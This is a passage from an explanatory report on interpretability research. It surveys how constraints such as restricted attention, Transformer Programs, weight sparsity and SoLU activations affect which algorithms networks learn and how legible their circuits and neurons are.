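They then trained many one-layer transformers at different "attention rates", from 0 (fully fixed attention) to 1 (normal attention). Low rates produced the Pizza and high rates the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. They also varied the width from 32 to 512 and found that wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width making the ordinary neurons more capable but helping attention less. All the networks they plotted were perfectly accurate on held-out pairs, so accuracy did not show which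 algorithm a network had learned.

This boundary describes a minority of the networks, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left mostly unexplained. The experiment also shows that simplifying one part of a network doesn't necessarily make the whole easier to understand. Fixed attention is trivial to read, but the Pizza algorithm is less familiar to people than the Clock.

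### Why small weights favour trigonometry

These experiments don't explain why a preference for small weights should lead to sines and cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove that it does in a simplified network. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a weight u for every value of the first number, a weight v for every value of the second, and an output weight w for every possible answer. It adds the two relevant input weights and squares the result:

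score of c = sum over neurons of (u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

The network's margin is the smallest gap, over all pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Larger weights increase every gap, so the theorem compares networks whose weights have the same total size. It measures total size with the L₂,₃ norm. Each neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of these sizes.

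The theorem applies when the modulus p is a prime above 2, the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and the data include all p² pairs. In every network with the largest possible margin, each active neuron's three sets of weights are then cosine waves of one shared frequency, and the phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the input waves. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. For p = 113, the network needs at least 448 neurons, and there are 56 frequencies.

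The main step of the proof concerns how much a neuron adds to the average gap between right and wrong answers. This amount is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's three sets of weights. Suppose the norm allows each set a total squared strength of 1. Putting all of it into one frequency contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, if the phases line up. Dividing it equally between two frequencies gives each a strength of 0.71, so the contribution is only 2 × 0.71³ ≈ 0.71. A neuron that mixes frequencies therefore adds less to the gap than a single-frequency neuron with weights of the same size.

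According to an earlier result, when a network minimises the task loss plus a penalty on its norm, its margin approaches the maximum as the penalty coefficient shrinks to zero. This holds only for the network with the lowest possible total, which gradient descent might not find. But in Morwani and colleagues' experiments, trained networks approached the predicted margin and had the predicted weights. Networks with standard neurons and ordinary weight decay came close to the predictions, with about 90% of a typical neuron's strength at a single frequency.

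The norm doesn't exclude other algorithms. A network constructed without single-frequency neurons also gets every pair right, but it has a smaller margin. The theorem also doesn't fully describe the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which had attention, was trained on only 30% of the pairs, and used 5 frequencies rather than 56.

The algorithm a constraint favours depends heavily on how simplicity is measured. A cosine-wave neuron is simple when described by its frequencies, but it has non-zero weights for nearly all of its 226 inputs, so a rule limiting each neuron to ten inputs would forbid it. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict the effects of sparse weights, or of the penalty on long connections in brain-inspired modular training.

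### When two solutions count as one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. So a network could add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one answer that fits both results.

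A prime modulus can't be broken up like this, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar. For each frequency, neurons respond to a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. The right answer stands out when the network combines all the frequencies.

The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with a modulus of 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times larger requires eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, whether the network was a Clock, a Pizza or a network without attention. Replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves usually preserved full accuracy.

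*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also reports that the architecture does change how many frequencies a network uses. In networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes, the number of frequencies was about half the modulus, as Morwani and colleagues' theorem predicts. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own codes for the numbers, reduced this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

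Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks use the Clock at all. They analysed the models Zhong and colleagues had released and found that the neurons of the Clock model receive the same disc of midpoints as those of the Pizza model. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They prove that the Clock's representation can't arise if first-layer neurons respond to simple sums of waves with suitably matched phases, and conclude that it "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut shape. The disc is a flattened version of this doughnut, and the researchers count both shapes as members of one family.

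Part of this dispute is factual and concerns whether normal attention multiplies the two inputs before they reach the neurons. Zhong and colleagues measured differences between their two models, but the later analysis suggests that these don't come from different geometry in the neurons' inputs. The rest of the dispute is about what "the same algorithm" means. The Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, distinct from a lookup table, if the phrase means the same abstract recipe, but they are two if it means the same sequence of operations. A count of algorithms is therefore not very informative without a stated level of detail.

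For legibility, it is sensible to count two algorithms as different when the difference changes what a reader would predict. For example, a reader would expect a network that uses a lookup table to fail on new pairs and one that uses rotation to succeed. The finding that weight decay selects rotation over memorisation therefore holds despite the dispute, but the finding that attention selects between the Clock and the Pizza is less secure. Some constraints may not change even the details of the algorithm, since OpenAI's sparse and ordinary models appear to share a bracket-counting circuit.

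### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, used constraints whose purpose is legibility. They restrict a transformer so that, after training, a fixed procedure can turn it into a Python program with the same behaviour. The main rules are:

- Each part of the network writes its result to its own reserved place, as a named variable, instead of adding it to a shared list of numbers.
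- Each attention component reads one variable to decide what to look for, one to compare it with, and one to copy.
- A table of yes-or-no entries determines what matches what. The component copies from a single matching position or, in a second version, counts the matches.
- Each block of neurons is a lookup table with two input variables. If each variable has 8 possible values, the table has 64 rows.

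The final step is less restricted. For each possible output, it adds up a weighted contribution from every variable, and the weights can be any numbers.

Gradient descent adjusts quantities a little at a time, so it can't work directly on yes-or-no choices. Training therefore starts with blends, such as 60% of one variable and 40% of another, and gradually sharpens them until each is a definite choice.

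The team tested the method on small tasks such as reversing a sequence, sorting it, counting symbols and checking brackets. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks. In finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words, the best program scored 76.1 on F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, while a small ordinary transformer scored 70.5.

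On the algorithmic tasks, ordinary transformers usually did better, except at counting, which is built into the programs. Both kinds of model got worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, but the programs declined much faster and were more than 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting.

Even these accuracies overstate how well the models do, because they count each output token separately. For *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 such models and also measured how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the percentages for the best models.

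| Task | Friedman and colleagues, tokens right | Lee and colleagues, tokens right | Lee and colleagues, whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 |
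| Add numbers of one or two digits | not tested | 75.1 | 2.7 |

### Algorithms that exist but that training misses

A score of 2.7% on addition could mean that no program of this form can add, or that training failed to find one that does. Writing a correct program by hand shows that one exists for inputs of a given size. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated part of this work for ordinary transformers by compiling a human-written program into a transformer's weights without training. Friedman and colleagues could write perfect Transformer Programs for many of the tasks on which training fell short, so they mostly blame training. Lee and colleagues also wrote correct programs for addition and for ranking by frequency.

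Lee and colleagues traced much of the loss to sharpening the blended choices into definite ones. Partway through one run on addition, the blended network got 90.5% of whole answers right, but when they converted it to definite choices at that point, the program got only 14.2%. When training did the sharpening instead, the run ended at 56.1%. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, five runs that differed only in their random starting point all exceeded 99.8% while blended. Only one kept 100% to the end, and the worst finished at 32%.

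Training on more pairs of two-digit numbers, along with more data overall, raised accuracy on addition from 2.7% to 58.5%. A somewhat larger network and a different training length brought it to 76.3%, so the original failure didn't occur because the constraint ruled out addition. More data alone was not enough. On ranking by frequency, raising the number of examples requested from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered accuracy.

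The constraint also increases the size of the network needed to represent some algorithms. In Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for addition, carries pass from one layer to the next, so adding n-digit numbers takes n + 2 layers. Their program for ranking by frequency needs a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V is the number of different symbols. With six symbols, doubling the length makes the table about 64 times larger. Nobody has shown that these programs are the smallest possible. But transformers whose attention must pick a single position are provably less expressive than ordinary ones, so some of the decline on longer inputs could be due to a limit of the architecture.

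One failure came from the training data, not from the constraint or the search. A program for counting symbols got every test answer right but returned six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code counted the seven symbols correctly, but it could not output seven because the training data had never included that count. Legibility directly helped with the repair, which was to retrain with larger counts. This produced five models that were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

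In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve both the search and the range of possible programs by changing how training sharpens its choices and allowing attention to use graded scores as well as strict matches. They report getting 80.8% of tokens right on ranking by frequency, up from 76.4%, with a program of 894 lines instead of 1,334, and 91.8% on counting equally frequent symbols, up from 66.8%. The second comparison is weak because Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.4% with the original method. When Lee and colleagues implemented the new method for ranking by frequency, it averaged 65%, against 82% for the original. Such large differences between implementations suggest that the search is still unreliable.

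Converting a network to code also doesn't guarantee that its algorithm is simple. Friedman and colleagues' sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied partly on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues examined had over 2,000 lines each. The researchers could explain individual mistakes, but they couldn't work out the full algorithm. In one case, a program correctly counted four copies of a symbol, but the final weighted sum used this count in a way that favoured the wrong answer.

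*Weights to Code* (2026) continues the work on extracting programs with its Discrete Transformer. But training may sometimes find a simple program without any legibility constraint. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) takes small, ordinary transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and translates them into code. The result is often a short, readable program, particularly when the network also works on inputs longer than those it trained on. In such cases, constraining the network's form may add little.

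## What do networks with mostly zero weights lose?

Networks with mostly zero weights need far more compute than ordinary networks to predict equally well, but experiments have not yet identified a computation that they can't learn at all. The benefit is that their circuits for simple tasks are much smaller than those found in ordinary networks, although researchers dispute how accurately these circuits describe what the whole network does.

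Weight sparsity limits only the number of connections in a network, so it is a looser constraint than the rules for Transformer Programs, which fix the form of every part. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI could therefore train sparse language models on billions of tokens of Python code.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Their typical model is a transformer with eight layers and a list of 2,048 numbers, or channels, for each token. Training works as usual, except that after every update the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still calculates updates for the zero weights, so a missing connection can return if its weight grows large enough.

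The network starts dense, and the share of weights that may be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also allow only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero. They found that this mild activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and legibility, but much stronger activation sparsity made it worse again.

One part of the model is deliberately dense, a table that scores every possible next token using only the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. Because of the table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

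### Circuits 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure legibility. In each, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with `+=` if it was defined as a string.

They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The search gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to a token's list. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the input. The search adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes. It stops at a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that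 always gives the right answer a probability of 86%. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

When a sparse and a dense model were matched for loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. The researchers also switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task fell severely, so the rest could not do the task by itself.

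The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head (one of the units that copy information between tokens) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. The copied signal determines which mark the model prints.

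How much capability a network loses for this legibility depends on its width. At a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. The wider network has no more connections to trace, but there are more places to put them. Doubling the width quadruples the possible positions, so each connection's position can carry two more bits of information, or 20 million more bits across 10 million nonzero weights.

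More training data did not have the same effect. It lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues describe several causes of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, but they don't measure them separately. One cause is that chips process scattered weights slowly. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion on everything else, so each useful multiplication takes at least 16 times as long. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would lose some efficiency, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any place takes up room.

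A program that skips the zeros can still save time overall. In the team's tests, the slower general-purpose circuits beat the fast ones once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. But training can't skip as much as running the finished model. The program calculates updates for all the weights to find out which connections should return, and this takes as much work as in a dense network of the same width. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. When the researchers kept only the most important of these averages, the models learned noticeably less well.

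Other drawbacks come from an inefficient search. The procedure leaves many neurons permanently inactive and probably explores too few patterns of connections. The network also stays well above its final density for much of the first half of training, which would take a great deal of compute at a larger scale.

None of these costs implies that a sparse network is unable to compute something. In fact, a simple construction shows that a wide enough sparse network can do whatever a dense one can. Suppose a sparse network is 32 times as wide as a dense one, and 1 in 1,000 of its weights may be nonzero. Its main weight matrices have 32 × 32 ≈ 1,000 times as many entries, so they may contain about as many nonzero weights as the dense network has in total. The sparse network could therefore hold a copy of the dense one in a corner and leave everything else at zero. (The tables that turn tokens into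 lists of numbers grow more slowly with width, so they would need a still wider network.)

This copy would do the same useful arithmetic as the original, but running it would take about 1,000 times as much computation if the hardware multiplied all the zeros too. It would also be exactly as hard to read, so zeros alone don't make a network legible. Sparsity helps when there are too few connections for training to produce a tangled solution.

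In this report's terms, weight sparsity means that computations need wider networks, but it does not exclude any computations. A given sparse network may still be too small for a task, and the superposition bounds suggest that the extra width needed could be considerable.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, give a sense of how much of what sparse networks lose comes from training them from scratch. They started with GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model. They replaced each of its main weight matrices with the product of two sparse ones, then adjusted the nonzero values while keeping the zeros fixed. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million.

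| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.884 billion | 3.45 |
| Converted GPT-2, before adjustment | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Converted GPT-2, after adjustment | 20.6 million | 3.44 |

The converted model reached the same loss with under 1% of the tokens. This figure leaves out the text that GPT-2 had already learned from, so it doesn't cover all the training involved. The comparison does suggest that turning a trained dense network into a sparse one takes little extra training. But only about 68% of the weights in these models were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and conversion might work much less well at that level of sparsity.

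Weight sparsity is only one way to limit how features interact. A note from the OpenAI project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that its advantage is certainty, because unconnected features cannot interfere with each other, but calls the expense of training a "terrible cost" of this advantage. Mack and colleagues restrict activations instead of weights, which is much less expensive.

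### How the model counts brackets

The most informative circuit in OpenAI's study closes Python lists. A flat list such as `[1, 2]` ends with one bracket, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` ends with two. The model has to predict which ending comes next.

The model begins by marking every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, paying about equal attention to each, and writes the result to a single channel. The model uses this average to estimate how deeply nested the list is. A second attention head applies a threshold, doing almost nothing when the average is low and making the model print two brackets when the average is high.

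Averaging is a poor way to count because the average also depends on the length of the text. In the invented example below, each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, and the model prints two brackets if the average is above 0.075.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]` (right) |
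| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model print two brackets after a flat list. Lengthening a nested list made it print only one, an error they call context dilution. This error closely tracked the drop in activation of the channel that holds the average, and it also occurred in dense models of similar capability.

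The short description leaves things out. The circuit has six main channels, and 283 connections link them to the rest of the network. The researchers omitted another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections, after finding that rescaling two of the main signals could largely replace them.

### Do sparse and dense networks learn the same algorithm?

Context dilution is evidence that sparse and dense models use the same algorithm, at least in part. The researchers found this weakness by reading the sparse circuit, and they might not otherwise have thought to look for it in a dense model. If two algorithms count as the same when a reader would predict the same behaviour from them, the two models match in this respect.

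But different algorithms can share a weakness. Any method that spreads its attention over the whole text gives each bracket less influence as the text gets longer. Networks may also fail on long lists just because they saw few of them in training. So the shared failure supports the idea that dense models also average over the text, but it doesn't show that they store the average in one channel or apply the threshold in the same way.

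Gao and colleagues also compared the models' losses on individual tokens. Tokens that were hard for the sparse model tended to be hard for the dense one, about as consistently as between two dense models trained from different random starting weights. This suggests that the models have similar abilities, but it is weaker evidence that they use similar methods, since an unpredictable token is hard for any model.

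In a more direct test, the researchers train a sparse model alongside a dense one that is already trained. They also train what they call bridges, which convert each model's activations into the other's at every stage. They train for accurate conversion, and also for a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other to give nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

In one test, the researchers took a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark and changed it from "double" to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of printing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, also worked but had a weaker effect.

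These tests covered two hand-picked channels in four-layer models. They show that the sparse model can help people find and change information in the dense one. But the training pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one, so the tests don't show that the two would have developed the same circuits independently.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared separately trained transformers with about 416 million parameters each. One version was dense, and the other four had 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights at zero. Sheng and Fu trained each version from three random starting points. The task was to write the next step of a short logical proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

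They extracted circuits from the dense and 75%-sparse models and listed the ten most important groups of connections in each. They measured overlap by dividing the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with three groups in common would score 3/17, or 0.18. The overlap averaged 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

When Sheng and Fu compared attention heads instead, the result was very different. The overlap was 0.666, but it fell to 0.028 when they broke ties between heads at random. Many heads had exactly the same score, and the program had originally broken ties by picking the heads that came first in its numbering, so it often picked heads with the same numbers in both models.

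So there is little evidence that the two models use the same parts. They could still use the same algorithm, because the same procedure can run in different places. In one example that the researchers examined closely, both models followed the same broad route, but with different components. Attention heads in the middle of the network selected what to copy, a later head wrote it to the final token's list, and blocks of neurons then raised the score of the right proof step.

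### Small circuits can mislead

Gao and colleagues list several limits of circuit size as a measure of legibility. Some neurons in their circuits still take part in unrelated tasks, and some concepts are spread across several neurons, especially in the more complex tasks. A little superposition may benefit the network even with so few connections. Making the network much wider might remove it.

Some channels, such as the one that records nesting depth, also carry information in how active they are, so explaining when they turn on isn't enough. To see how common this is, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much worse the circuit became. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated this better when the network had more nonzero weights. Extra sparsity made the models harder to read by this measure, though easier to read as judged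 by circuit size.

More seriously, the search may find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Here too, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, although on one of the three tasks only two of the three sparse models did.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. The original task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" if the name was female. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. No sensible language model would have a circuit for this, yet the search produced one by switching nodes off. The circuit was over 95% accurate and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

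Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for a circuit 100 times on sentences about one male and one female character, and 77 runs found an accurate one. Many of these circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. That rule always fails when both characters have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. These circuits therefore misrepresented how the full model worked, even though they were small and accurate on the sentences used to find them.

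Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. The criticism may also apply less strongly to the circuits from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, because they set inactive nodes to their average values, while Drori set them to zero. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits. With that approach, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

The results do raise a doubt about comparisons of circuit size. Drori's sparse models were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, and part of their advantage could come from giving the search many more nodes to build a circuit from. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a search method that finds only circuits the model actually uses.

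Yan and colleagues found a related problem in the sparse model they trained from scratch. On two of their four tasks, disabling the circuit hardly hurt the model's performance or even improved it. Other parts of the network may have been performing these tasks, which would be a form of displacement. But the researchers may also have picked the wrong units, because they chose the circuits with a quick estimate of each unit's importance. In OpenAI's experiments, a method of this type found much larger circuits than the full search did.

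### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid searching for circuits by studying each weight separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the weight matters when the current token is `import` or `from`.

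A good rule has to cover the places where the weight matters and exclude those where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, those other places account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. To pass, a rule had to score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of the text.

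The researchers tested the rules on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote them. The strictest test required a good average score over ten separate samples of text and accounted for how much the score varied between them. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, based on weights sampled from each model's blocks of neurons.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
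|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

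This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes individual connections more meaningful, and it doesn't depend on the disputed search for circuits. But part of the gap arises because a dense network spreads its computation over far more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. The test may therefore miss very faint patterns. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test.

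The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers. Separate rules for its nine input weights pick out numbers with one, two or three digits, among other things. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they don't explain how the model uses the information. Because most of the rules depend on only one to three neighbouring tokens, the method would reject a weight that matters throughout a quotation.

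### Larger sparse models

Gao and colleagues could not keep their models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described going past that size as a challenge in November 2026. The later experiments have used larger networks or ordinary web text but have not shown that a much larger model can have both very sparse weights and readable circuits.

Sheng and Fu's models are the largest of these, with about 42 million nonzero weights even when 90% of the weights are zero. The table gives the percentage of proof steps that the models got exactly right, first after training on examples and then after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training favours the successful ones.

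| Weights at zero | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 93.7 |
| 25% | 66.6 | 93.7 |
| 50% | 67.3 | 99.0 |
| 75% | 69.9 | 96.6 |
| 90% | 74.2 | 98.3 |

Sparsity did not reduce accuracy here and may have improved it. When the researchers made the training examples more varied, the 90%-sparse models' lead after the first stage shrank from 15 points to between two and four. The task was also very narrow. Models that got about 96% of the usual proofs right fell to around 0.5% when the researchers changed the irrelevant statements that accompany each proof. A network with far more weights than such a task needs can probably lose most of them without harm, which isn't true of a language model that is still improving as it grows.

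These models were not especially legible either. In the sparsest version, one in ten weights was nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. When Sheng and Fu searched for the smallest circuits that stayed within a set loss, the circuits averaged about 42,000 nodes across all versions, including the dense one.

Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, rather than train frontier models this way. They would then search the sparse models for circuits that also occur in larger dense models. They also suggest using bridges to study only a few important behaviours of a frontier model, such as deception, which would take much less compute than explaining everything it does. They warn that the circuits for complex behaviour could be too large for people to follow without automated help, and that capable models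 may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

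## What happens when only a few neurons may be active at once?

A language model that may use only a few neurons at a time has to be wider, or train on more text, to predict as well as an ordinary one, but its neurons are usually much easier to understand. One such design also needs much less extra training compute than weight sparsity does. However, these designs limit activity in only some parts of the network. In an early example from 2022, features that the constraint discouraged seem to have passed through it as weak signals.

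Limiting how many neurons may be active at once discourages superposition. It leaves less room to spread a feature over several neurons, so training pushes the network toward giving each feature its own neuron.

### Making neurons compete

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons in each block compete instead. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, used an activation function called SoLU:

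SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a block. Softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Each neuron then outputs its input multiplied by its share. A neuron whose input is far above the rest outputs nearly its full input, but a feature spread across several neurons is weakened. If a block has four neurons and a feature gives each of them an input of 1, every share is a quarter and each neuron outputs only 0.25.

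On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed as if they were 30–50% smaller. The loss was greater for larger models. One would expect this if ordinary networks benefit from superposition.

The team then restored the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Layer normalisation shifts a list of numbers so that their average is zero, then rescales them to a standard spread. At every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the models now performed about as well as ordinary models whose parameter counts were within about 5% of theirs.

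Three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading the passages that activated it most, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. The interpretable neurons included separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers don't know why, but neurons in larger models may represent concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise. Normalisation may account for part of the gain, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

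### How a faint signal gets through

The invented example below shows what happens to four neurons in both steps. The first neuron represents only one feature, and another feature is spread over the last two.

| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Second only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.37, 0.37 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
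| Both | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04 | 1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57 |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature is only a tenth as strong as the one with its own neuron, so someone looking for strong activations would overlook it. Normalisation then enlarges it until the two patterns are equally large overall. When both features are present, the one with its own neuron dominates and the spread-out one nearly vanishes. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that their models have two tiers of features, in which those with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present and the spread-out ones have a large effect only when the others are absent.

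Normalisation also cancels the division in SoLU's softmax. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and normalisation gives the same result whatever that total is. A network that used x × eˣ instead, with no competition between neurons, would therefore behave identically. The competition changes only the values that researchers inspect, and has no effect on what reaches the rest of the network.

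This is the clearest case of displacement inside a network, but the evidence is only moderately strong. The arithmetic proves that a faint signal can get through, but not that training uses it. The recovery in performance fits the idea, but normalisation may also have made training work better, which is why the researchers added it. They also compared passages that activated a neuron to different degrees, and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning after normalisation. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" and found a striking difference, but he knew which passages came from before the normalisation and which from after. Together, these findings make displacement likely but don't show how much of the model's ability depends on it. Deleting the faint activations and measuring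 the rise in loss would be a more direct test.

The readability scores cover only strong activations before normalisation, so they can't settle the question. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active, particularly in a design that favours clear strong activations.

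*Interpretability isn't free*, an online response to SoLU, argued that because of superposition, a more readable model of the same size should perform worse. This assumes that ordinary training already makes good use of every neuron. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found exceptions in very small networks. They gave neurons clearer meanings without increasing the loss, just by changing which of several solutions training settled on. The clearer solutions had moderately negative biases, constants that keep a neuron silent unless its input is fairly strong. In these networks, the constraint selected a more readable solution that performed just as well, but nobody has shown that large language models have such solutions.

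### One active neuron can have several meanings

Even the strictest limit on activity doesn't guarantee readable neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because there are no combinations of neurons to read, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

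Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. In the other three-quarters of cases it has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
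- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

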